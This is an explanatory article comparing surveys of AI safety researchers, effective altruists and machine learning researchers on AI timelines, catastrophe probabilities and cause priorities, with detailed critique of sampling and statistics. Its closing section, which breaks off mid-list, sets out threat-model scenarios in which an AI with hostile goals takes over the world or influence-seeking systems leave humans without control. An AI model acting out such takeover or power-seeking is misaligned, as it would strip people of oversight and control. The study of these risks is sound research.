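# How AI safety researchers' views compare with those of effective altruists and machine learning researchers

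## The three groups and the ways their views are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and reducing the risk from AI is one of its causes. Machine learning researchers develop the methods computers use to learn from data, and almost all current AI relies on these methods. Since 2016, several organisations have surveyed one or more of these overlapping groups about when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a disaster.

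None of the three groups is an ideal judge of the danger from AI. Machine learning researchers know the technology, but most of them do not study catastrophe. Safety researchers do, but people who found the danger far-fetched would probably have chosen another career, so some of the group's worry comes from who joins the field. Effective altruists have to rank AI against problems such as malaria and factory farming, often as outsiders to the technology. If all three groups gave the same answers, self-selection would be a poor explanation for the worry. Where their answers differ, the cause may be different beliefs or only differences in how the questions were asked.

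### Who belongs to each group

No degree or licence defines a safety researcher, and people disagree about the field's boundaries. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a broad test under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on biased hiring software would count. The paper argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this test if asked, but that people in the field often speak and act as if it were narrower. Surveys of safety researchers mostly follow the narrower usage and sample people who work on severe harm from advanced systems, including systems that escape human control.

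AI safety researchers are a small group. By one count, known AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy in September 2025, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The count misses academics who work on safety without using the label, and includes some people at broad institutes who spend much of their time on other subjects.

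In practice, who counts as a member of a group can depend on which websites people read. AE Studio, a company with its own research programme in alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The alignment researchers in its data are therefore, more or less, forum readers who say they do alignment research. AE Studio promised to donate $40 to charity for each alignment researcher with a current grant, but funding was a weak test of membership because the company generally kept the other respondents in the analysis too.

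Effective altruists (EAs) mostly define themselves. The invitation to the movement's own survey, *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, welcomed anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with its community "however loosely", and 2,078 people answered. The size of the movement depends heavily on how loose the engagement may be. The Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA, which runs many of the movement's conferences and courses, counts the people who use its programmes by how far they have gone:

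| Level of engagement | People in 2025 | An example of what qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the ideas | 58,000 | Viewing three pages of the movement's website |
| Engaging repeatedly | 10,000 | Completing an online course |
| Starting to take substantial action | 4,900 | Attending an EA Global conference |
| Making significant contributions | about 2,700 | Holding a recognisably high-impact job after using CEA's programmes |

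In the top three rows, anyone who qualifies for a deeper level is also counted at the shallower ones. CEA measures the last row differently and leaves out people whose main contribution is money.

An older estimate put the number of highly engaged effective altruists at roughly 2,300. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* had 926 highly engaged respondents, and the research organisation assumed that the survey had reached about 40% of all such people. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since a reach of 30% would have implied about 3,100.

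Effective altruism's focus on AI is linked to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On this view, human extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents all later generations from existing, and even a modest chance of it can outweigh large present harms. People who are not longtermists can also fear AI, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who already exist. But effective altruists who reject longtermism have one less reason to prioritize AI over global health, which matters in surveys that measure priorities instead of probabilities.

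Machine learning researchers are by far the largest of the three groups, and the easiest to find because they publish. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, and about 26,400 people registered to attend, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

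Survey organisers use such papers to decide whom to survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers, conducted in September and October 2019, each of whom had a paper accepted at one of two leading conferences. AI Impacts, a research group that runs the recurring Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), started with authors at two venues and expanded to six in 2023, which gave it around 20,000 people to contact, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Selecting people by publication is transparent and doesn't depend on an organiser's opinion about who counts as an expert. It still gives odd results in borderline cases, because a doctoral student with one accepted paper qualifies while an engineer who trains the largest models at a secretive company may not.

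### Where the groups overlap

One person can belong to all three groups. Many safety researchers are effective altruists or came to AI safety through the movement, and the two communities share forums and funders. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, appears in the acknowledgments of about 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers at the three top machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. That is roughly ten times as often as any other philanthropic funder.

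The boundary between AI safety and machine learning research has moved. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, largely outside the universities. But safety papers also rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three top machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (before that year's NeurIPS), according to an automated reading of titles and abstracts. Only about 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. So a good deal of published safety research now comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, some of whom may never have read LessWrong. A forum survey would miss these people, and a survey of conference authors would count them as machine learning researchers.

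Safety researchers probably made up less than a tenth of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, which limits their influence on the results. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the topic as a particular interest. Nearly all safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, as would some other people, so the figure is a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of the sample.

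To limit overlap between the groups, AE Studio aimed its EA questionnaire at people who do not work on technical alignment. This keeps the two samples reasonably distinct, but it also removes some of the effective altruists most committed to AI as a cause. The EA sample may therefore seem less committed to it than the movement as a whole.

### Three ways of comparing them

AE Studio's surveys are an example of paired questionnaires, in which two communities fill in separate forms with the same structure at about the same time. Both forms asked about background, personality and moral values before turning to opinions. A weakness of this method is that the forms can differ where a reader most wants a comparison, as AE Studio's did by giving each community statements specific to its own field.

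Another approach is to give several groups the same questionnaire. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them by job into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. All had taken graduate-level machine learning courses or worked professionally in the field for at least a year. Because everyone answered the same questions, differences in wording can't explain differences between the groups. But the groups are small. If the 111 people were split evenly, each group would have 37, and one person would shift a group's percentage by almost three points. Sorting by job is also a judgement call, since a professor who works on safety fits two of the labels.

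Most comparisons rely on separate surveys, such as one of conference authors and another of forum readers. Separate surveys can have much larger samples than a single survey covering several groups, but any gap between their results may come from differences in wording, date or recruitment. Dates matter more here than in most opinion research because researchers who answered in 2019, for example, had never seen ChatGPT. Surveys also ask for different kinds of answers, and converting a probability of catastrophe within a century into a level of agreement with a sentence, or the reverse, takes a good deal of guessing.

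### How to read the answers

Many of the opinion questions use a five-point agreement scale, from "strongly disagree" through a neutral middle to "strongly agree". Analysts turn the answers into numbers to summarise them. AE Studio scored its questions about causes and research directions from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising" and added up the points. Scoring answers this way assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, which nobody has checked with the respondents.

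Averages on such a scale can also mislead. A cause gets a mean score of 0 if ten people are all neutral about it, but also if five find it very promising and five find it very unpromising. The share of people who agree is often more informative. Totals are useful for ranking items within one sample but not for comparing samples of different sizes, because about 250 effective altruists can give a cause up to 500 points while about 125 alignment researchers can give it only 250.

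Probability estimates need different care, because a few very high answers can dominate the mean. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, or middle answer when they are ranked, is 5%. The mean, or sum divided by five, is 108/5 = 21.6%. If the most worried person lowers their answer from 90% to 40%, the mean falls to 11.6% and the median stays the same. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median could therefore show a fourfold gap between two groups with identical opinions. The median can also hide real differences. Five people who answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% have the same median as the first group, although none of them thinks a catastrophe is likely.

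People may not mean the small percentages they write down. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own figures, partly because someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. That seems right, but it does not settle which way of asking produces the better-considered answer.

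In 2023, 15% of the people invited to take ESPAI responded. AI Impacts compares this response rate with 4% for a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) and a median of 26% across 199 surveys that Hamilton analysed in 2003. Hamilton's analysis also suggests a response rate of only around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

A low response rate skews a survey's results when people with some opinions are more likely to reply than people with others, a problem known as non-response bias. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI. If 30% of the worried researchers reply and 10% of the others do, there will be 6 worried answers and 8 unworried ones, and the worried share will appear to be 43% instead of 20%. If both kinds reply at the same rate, however low, the expected share stays at 20%. AE Studio posted its surveys on forums, and nobody knows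 how many people saw the posts, so those surveys have no response rate.

### Why the terms need definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at or above human level across most intellectual work. "Most" and "human level" are vague, and small changes in the definition can move forecasts a long way. ESPAI respondents forecast both high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation. They date full automation decades later, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same. Two groups can therefore give very different years for "AGI" without disagreeing about the technology.

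An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of human control or potential that is comparably severe and permanent. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes one. Someone might think AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone and a further 12% chance of leaving people alive but permanently powerless. Their P(doom) is 15% under the full definition, but 3% if the question mentions only extinction.

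The time limit and the cause also matter. AI Impacts has used three versions of its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One covers future AI advances in general, one limits the outcome to the next 100 years, and one covers only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. A separate question uses the looser phrase "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction as the example. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents assign is for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other disasters when given the chance.

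## Effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed side by side

The most direct comparison of effective altruists with AI safety researchers comes from two questionnaires that AE Studio ran in early 2024. The two groups were similar in much of their temperament but differed in their moral values. The effective altruists rated AI as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare, yet predicted that their own community would put it first. Rethink Priorities' EA Survey has asked far more effective altruists about causes, and its results mostly don't support the lower rating for AI.

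### How AE Studio ran the surveys

About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists (EAs) filled in AE Studio's two Google Forms surveys. AE Studio told alignment researchers to expect 10 to 15 minutes of simple questions in *Survey for alignment researchers!* and told EAs that *Survey for EAs* would take 5 to 10 minutes. It offered to donate $40 per respondent to an organisation the respondent chose, though EAs qualified only if they worked more than five hours a week in a specific cause area. AE Studio stopped adding donations on 9 March 2024 but kept accepting answers.

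Both questionnaires included standard psychological scales. One scale measured the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and another measured moral values. Shorter scales covered topics such as self-control and willingness to take risks. These questions were worded the same for both groups, so their answers can be compared directly.

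The last part asked respondents for their own opinions and later for their guesses about their group's opinions. For example, EAs rated how far they agreed that effective altruism is a force for good in the world, and later how far "the EA community as a whole" believes it. This let AE Studio compare each group's views with its members' guesses about them. But in this part EAs rated causes such as global health and AI risk, while alignment researchers rated research directions within their own field, so AE Studio never asked both groups the same question about the danger of AI.

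AE Studio called the project exploratory and said others should repeat it with a narrower focus. It pursues neglected approaches to alignment and reads parts of the results as a reason to fund them, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Sceptics can check its work using the anonymised answers and analysis tool it has published.

### Who answered

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
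|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly under 30 | Mostly over 30 |
| Men for each woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Self-described conservatives | 4 people | 2 people |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |

The EA respondents look much like those in other surveys of the movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, which 3,567 people completed, 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. In the 2024 wave, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women, and the median age was 31.

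There is no comparable census of alignment researchers, but a commenter from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, gave some figures. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 12 men for each woman among its mentors and 4 among its trainees. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 that winter to 2.6 the following summer. A ratio of nine to one is therefore plausible for established researchers, though the newest entrants seem to be more mixed. AE Studio saw a hint of the same pattern when it split its own sample at six months' experience, with a ratio of about five to one in the less experienced group.

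### Moral values and personality

The questionnaire on moral values gave each person three scores. *Traditionalism* covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability. *Compassion* covers empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable. *Liberty* covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but EAs scored higher on compassion than alignment researchers. Most people in both groups scored near the middle on liberty, though alignment researchers leaned towards it and EAs leaned away from it.

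AE Studio compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first group's member scores higher, with ties counting as half. This count, U, would be about 15,625 if the two groups had identical values, since 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers make 31,250 pairs. AE Studio reports U = 8,349 for compassion and U = 16,035 for liberty, with p ≈ 0 for both. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two populations didn't differ.

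The compassion result is very far from chance, but with those sample sizes the liberty result is not, because its test statistic of 16,035 is close to the midpoint. It fits the reported p-value only if fewer people were included in the test. With 200 EAs and 124 alignment researchers, for example, the midpoint would be 12,400 and both differences would be highly significant. A random EA would then score higher than a random alignment researcher on compassion about two times in three, and lower on liberty about as often. The test probably did include fewer people, since people skip questions, but the liberty result should be rechecked before anyone relies on it heavily.

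The personality gaps are smaller. EAs were more agreeable (t = 3.07, p = 0.0023) and more conscientious (t = 2.78, p = 0.0058) than alignment researchers. Here t is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap. With samples of this size, both gaps are about a third of a standard deviation. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the EA would be more agreeable about 60% of the time.

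AE Studio also tested many traits, and running more tests makes false positives more likely. A common correction is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the five personality traits alone, the threshold would be 0.01, and both results pass. Including the three moral scores and four of the shorter scales would lower it to about 0.004, and only agreeableness passes.

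Some of these gaps may come from the groups' different sex ratios. Women score higher than men on agreeableness in most personality research, and the EA sample had a far larger share of women. The reported tests compare the two groups' raw scores, so they cannot separate the effect of being an alignment researcher from the effect of being a man. The compassion result has the same problem.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers differed from the general population in similar ways. Both groups scored higher on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion than the sample used to validate the personality scales. More than 70% of respondents across the two surveys were extremely patient about money, preferring a larger sum later to a smaller one soon. Fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk. Although both groups scored higher on neuroticism, the people who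 lead or help to lead alignment organisations included a cluster of extreme optimists. Optimism here is a personality trait, measured with items about seeing the glass as half full, and does not indicate what they expect from AI.

AE Studio suggests that the difference in compassion makes EAs more receptive to work with plainly humanitarian results. This is a reasonable guess, since someone moved mainly by the suffering of identifiable people or animals has reason to favour malaria nets or farm reform over research on a future technology. But AE Studio did not report whether the more compassionate EAs rated AI risk lower, which would be the natural test of this explanation.

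Respondents also misjudged which qualities their own communities value. They chose the single quality that they thought makes a person most effective, then predicted which one their community would choose. EAs overestimated how many would pick high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated support for a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and skill with people. Alignment researchers made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

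### How effective altruists rated AI risk and other causes

AE Studio asked EAs how promising they found each cause and ranked the causes by total score, with each answer worth −2 to +2 points. Global health and development, animal welfare, and a category combining research on causes with effective giving ranked highest. AI risk and existential risk in general ranked lower. When the same people predicted the community's ratings, they put AI risk and existential risk at the top.

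AE Studio reports an actual mean of 3.84 and a predicted mean of 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, apparently for AI risk (U = 14,264, p ≈ 0). Subtracting 3 converts these to points, so the average EA gave AI risk 0.84 points and expected others to give it 1.43. Across 250 respondents, the actual total was about 210 points out of a possible 500, and the predicted total was about 360.

These EAs gave AI risk an average rating of 3.84, just short of "somewhat promising", so they thought well of it as a cause, though they rated other causes higher. This matters for the comparison with machine learning researchers, because someone who rates AI risk below malaria may still consider an AI catastrophe quite likely and only think that extra money or effort would achieve more elsewhere.

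Support for longtermism was weaker. About 25% of EAs agreed that longtermist causes should be the primary focus of effective altruism, and about 45% disagreed. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards such causes had been good and 35% disagreed, according to figures later given by Cameron Berg, one of the researchers behind the surveys (the original write-up put agreement at about 25%). Respondents had predicted that more than 40% of the community would agree with each statement. Opinion was similarly spread out on whether the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, reflected deeper problems in effective altruism.

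AE Studio points out that EAs' predictions about each other, though very inaccurate, match where the money goes. Open Philanthropy and other large funders give existential risk a great deal of weight, and EAs may mistake the funders' priorities for the community's. Conversations on the EA Forum could have the same effect if people who work on AI post more often than everyone else.

The survey's design may also explain part of the gap. Its EA form was meant for people outside technical alignment research, but it asked them to predict the views of the whole community, which includes alignment researchers, so their predictions and their own answers described different populations. Respondents also had to summarize the views of thousands of people with one point on the scale. Suppose 45% of EAs find AI risk very promising and the rest are spread evenly over the other four answers. The most common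 answer is 5, but the average is about 3.6. A respondent who knew this and picked 5 because it was the most common answer would still have counted as mistaken. AE Studio suggested letting people predict the full spread of answers in future surveys.

### Objections to the samples

Several readers doubted that AE Studio had reached the people it wanted. One LessWrong commenter gave up on the alignment survey because it was long and had many compulsory questions. The commenter expected those who finished it to be junior and not to value their time highly, and thought that an unfamiliar for-profit company would put off experienced researchers. Another reader finished the survey in half an hour and spent about half of that on optional written answers.

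AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed the employers of respondents who chose to name them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. The list is weak evidence, since one employee is enough to put an organisation on it. The figures on funding and experience are stronger evidence, and make it unlikely that most of the sample were hobbyists. Still, only 40% had two years' experience, so the sample was fairly inexperienced.

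The donation offer may have drawn in some people for reasons unrelated to the survey. One respondent said that AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, had shared the link in its Slack workspace, and that they took part so it would receive the $40. They weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 donations from the alignment survey, 37 went to AI Safety Camp. Berg replied that only 7 of the 124 alignment respondents had said they were involved with the programme, and that its public appeal for funds could explain why so many respondents chose it.

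AE Studio deliberately kept membership loose. When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged anyone associated with alignment to respond. On the EA side, a reader complained that the five-hour threshold excluded them from the "actively involved", although they gave away all their income above a cap and volunteered for an animal charity. AE Studio kept the threshold for donations but said it wanted such people's answers too.

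The donations also give some idea of who the EAs were. AE Studio paid out for 164 of them, roughly two thirds of the sample. The others either did not meet the threshold or answered after 9 March, so it is hard to check Berg's later claim that the sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged EAs. Sorting the 164 donations by the recipients' work gives this result:

| Recipient's work | Donations | Share |
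|---|---|---|
| Animals | 81 | 49% |
| Global health and wellbeing | 56 | 34% |
| Long-term future, nuclear security and biosecurity | 22 | 13% |
| Founding new charities | 5 | 3% |

Half of the eligible EAs chose an animal organisation for their donation, including 31 who chose Wild Animal Initiative. Donations don't necessarily match ratings, since someone who worries about AI might reasonably think that $40 does more good for farmed chickens. Still, the share is strikingly high and suggests that the survey reached many animal advocates, which would help explain why animal welfare did well in the ratings.

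Another commenter pointed out that many alignment researchers are also EAs and saw no good way to handle the overlap, since including them would tilt the EA results towards AI and excluding them would tilt the results away from it. AE Studio replied that its main findings held up when it filtered the data in different ways. Both surveys had also asked respondents how involved they were in alignment, and the answers differed so much that the company was confident it had two distinct samples.

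The overlap between the groups is a minor problem for the results on values and personality, because people who belong to both would make the groups look more alike. It is a bigger problem for the cause ratings. Suppose the EA form had turned away 40 alignment researchers who would all have rated AI risk 5 out of 5. Adding them to 250 people with an average of 3.84 would raise the average to (250 × 3.84 + 40 × 5)/290 = 4.0. The exclusion could therefore explain part of the gap between 3.84 and the predicted 4.43, but it could explain the whole gap only if a large number of alignment researchers were missing.

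CaML hand-picked its researchers instead of recruiting openly. Its *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) describes a panel of 14 researchers who privately rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale, for comparison with forum readers' answers. Unlike AE Studio, CaML gave both groups the same statements about AI. But most of the panel specialise in s-risks (risks of vast suffering), so they are an unusual sample of the field. In a comment on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, one reader objected that he could strongly disagree or strongly agree depending on how he defined the terms. Because the panel is so small and the statements are so vague, the exercise is more useful for prompting debate than for measuring opinion.

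### Does "promising" mean "should come first"?

A researcher at Rethink Priorities made the most serious challenge to the cause ratings, saying that AE Studio had overstated its result. In Rethink Priorities' own data, global poverty was slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was clearly behind both. The researcher also thought that AE Studio, by calling EAs' views of longtermism "lukewarm", had obscured a division between highly engaged EAs, who favour longtermist causes, and less engaged ones, who favour causes with nearer-term benefits.

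Some of the disagreement was about the wording of the question. AE Studio asked how promising each cause is, so respondents could call every cause very promising. Respondents to the EA Survey say how much of the available resources each cause should receive, which forces them to think about trade-offs. "Promising" can also suggest that something is new and unproven, so a person might use it for a small cause but not for an established one they consider more important. The Rethink Priorities researcher admitted that this couldn't explain everything, because AE Studio's respondents rated global health highly and it is among the oldest and largest causes in the movement.

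The statements about longtermism have similar problems. An EA could want longtermist causes to receive the most money but still dislike the idea of a "primary focus", perhaps because they think the movement should stay open to all causes. Someone else could approve of longtermism but think the movement handled the shift badly.

Berg agreed that the two surveys had measured different things, and said that for guiding decisions he would put more trust in Rethink Priorities' figures, which came from a larger sample and a more precise question. He still defended the narrower claim that EAs disagree about whether the shift towards longtermism was good. In the EA Forum version of the results, the heading changed from EAs having lukewarm views about longtermism to EAs being "not collectively aligned" about it.

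He conceded less on engagement. He argued that low engagement could not explain his sample's preference for global health and animals, because the sample was made up of active EAs. He also compared how newer and more experienced EAs rated AI risk and found no difference at any cut-off he tried. But he acknowledged that years in the movement are a poor measure of commitment, since someone can spend ten years doing little more than reading a newsletter.

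Berg also pointed to a Rethink Priorities report in which dissatisfied EAs complained about too much attention to AI and too little to animals and global health. The Rethink Priorities researcher replied that these complaints came from a small part of the sample. Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement, 22% mentioned its choice of causes and 16% mentioned an excessive focus on AI or existential risk. Only 38 people mentioned the choice of causes without complaining about that focus, of whom 8 mentioned animals and 4 mentioned global poverty. Complaints are also a bad measure of the balance of opinion, because they leave out people who are happy with the emphasis on AI.

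### What the EA Survey found

The EA Survey has run since the middle of the last decade, and its two most recent full waves, in 2022 and 2024, came before and after AE Studio's study. Less than two weeks after AE Studio's post, Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported the results of the 2022 wave and a 2023 supplement. Respondents rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind.

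The newest wave, from 2024, had around 1,850 answers to the questions about causes, more than seven times as many as AE Studio had from EAs. Respondents rated each cause on a five-level scale, from no resources to "top priority".

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
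| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risk and global health tied for first place on average. Climate change divided respondents, with 35% rating it a top or near-top priority and 38% wanting it to receive few resources or none. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* also reports that at least half of respondents thought each cause on the list, including the lowest-ranked, deserved significant resources or more.

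Support for reducing AI risk and for animal welfare has risen steadily since the survey first asked about them, and they were the only two causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024. This gives some support to AE Studio's results, because its sample's enthusiasm for animal welfare is less unusual compared with the newer data than with the older data. Animal welfare still rates below AI risk in the larger survey, however.

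In the EA Survey, respondents who described their engagement as considerable or high rated AI risk and animal welfare higher than other respondents did, and rated global health and climate change lower. Engagement remained the strongest predictor of people's priorities when Rethink Priorities controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, student status and the year a person joined. Moss and Schmiess had also found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement.

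In a separate question, respondents divided the movement's resources between broad kinds of causes. Highly engaged EAs gave an average of 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged EAs gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

These averages make AE Studio's finding on longtermism easier to believe. Across the whole 2024 sample, respondents gave longtermist causes about 35% of the imagined budget, near-term human causes about 37% and animals about 24%. Someone who would give longtermist causes a third of the money could consistently deny that they should be the movement's primary focus. Respondents were also neutral on average about the strong longtermist claim that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Their answers clustered in two groups, one agreeing and one disagreeing, whereas answers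 to AE Studio's question about the shift towards longtermism clustered around the middle.

The larger EA Survey also found the movement divided over longtermism, but it contradicts AE Studio's result on the rank of AI risk. AE Studio's respondents predicted that the community would rate AI risk near the top, and that prediction was closer to the EA Survey's results than their own ratings were. They may have known their community well but been an unusual part of it.

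People tended to rate AI risk higher if they agreed with longtermism, were comfortable with long shots that could have a large impact, or rejected the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. If the EAs most committed to work on AI are also the least inclined to defer, a survey showing that most machine learning researchers are less worried might not change their views much.

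A reader of the 2024 results asked whether AI risk should count as a longtermist cause, given that many EAs expect the danger within ten years. Rethink Priorities answered that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much of the budget to longtermist causes. But the category's label included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about the next decade could also have given money to it.

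The EA Survey isn't a random sample either, and its number of respondents fell by about 42% between 2022 and 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 465 respondents to the 2020 survey, or 23%, came to it through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that heavily emphasises AI. A survey with many such readers might overstate support for AI work. Still, the EA Survey has found AI risk at or near the top in several waves, with samples many times larger than AE Studio's. If AE Studio's ranking were correct, it would take a large and persistent bias to produce the EA Survey's results.

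### Staff and leaders of the movement

Answers from people who work in effective altruism help settle whether AE Studio's result reflects its focus on active members. In the exchange with Berg, the Rethink Priorities researcher gave separate results for more than 500 respondents employed by EA organisations and about 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare, though the latter two had respectable support. These respondents most resemble the "actively involved" EAs AE Studio wanted, but their order of priorities is roughly the reverse of the one it found.

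Leaders are harder to survey because there are so few of them. For the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, Rethink Priorities worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to question 25 people at a gathering for leaders of the movement's central organisations. A shorter version sent to other EA organisations received only seven replies. The questions covered funding needs, the skills the movement would soon need most and the value of different kinds of new staff. The answers can show what leaders want to hire for, but they are a very indirect measure of how dangerous those leaders think AI is.

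## What safety researchers say about the risk and about their own field

In surveys of safety researchers, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from 10% to 30%, and individual estimates within each survey differ far more than that. AE Studio did not ask alignment researchers for this estimate. Those in its sample generally did not think their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. They rated tests and studies of existing models as the most promising research and theory as the least promising. Experts in a more recent ranking also favoured testing, although it is less clear that they agree about theory.

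### Two early surveys of the risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He contacted MIRI's research team and some former OpenAI employees directly. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed it on to colleagues. Forty-four people, or about 38%, replied.

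Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but they named different causes. One was a lack of technical safety research, compared with a world that made a huge effort, such as Bensinger's example of 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI. The other was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

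| Cause of the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted | 30% | about 40% |

One respondent put the probability of disaster at 1.9% from a lack of safety research and 2% from misbehaving systems, while another answered 98% and 96%. Several people gave misbehaving systems the higher probability because they thought researchers might find a way to make AI safe that developers then ignored or applied badly, in which case more research would not have prevented the disaster. One respondent answered 20% for a lack of research and 90% for misbehaving systems for roughly this reason.

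Respondents from MIRI were much more pessimistic than the other respondents. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked there, and their mean answer about misbehaving systems was 80%. Excluding them lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. The mean was 28% among people who named a different employer and 45% among the 17 who named none, some of whom may also have worked at MIRI.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. When he asked a similar question, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave an answer above 10%.

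The phrase "drastically less" was also ambiguous. One respondent noted that a wonderful future might still fall far short of an even better one, and chose a number between the answers for the two readings. Bensinger said he would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of it. Someone who expects people to survive and prosper but waste a fifth of their potential could therefore answer either way.

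For the other early survey, in August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses, a rate of 56% (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

The median in the 2020 survey was a third of Bensinger's median for misbehaving systems, even though its question also covered wars and deliberate misuse. The MIRI staff in Bensinger's sample explain some of the gap, since only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked there. But Bensinger's mean was still about 35% without the known MIRI staff, so the gap must have other causes too.

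The answer format may explain the difference. Bensinger let people write in any number, while the 2020 form offered a list of percentages. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Knowing that Bensinger considered the risk high may also have influenced his respondents. The medians differed by a factor of three even though the surveys were only nine months apart and reached some of the same organisations, so neither median can safely be taken to represent the whole field.

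### Which catastrophe they expected

The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to find out what kind of disaster safety researchers had in mind. Participants assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability between these scenarios:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
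- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

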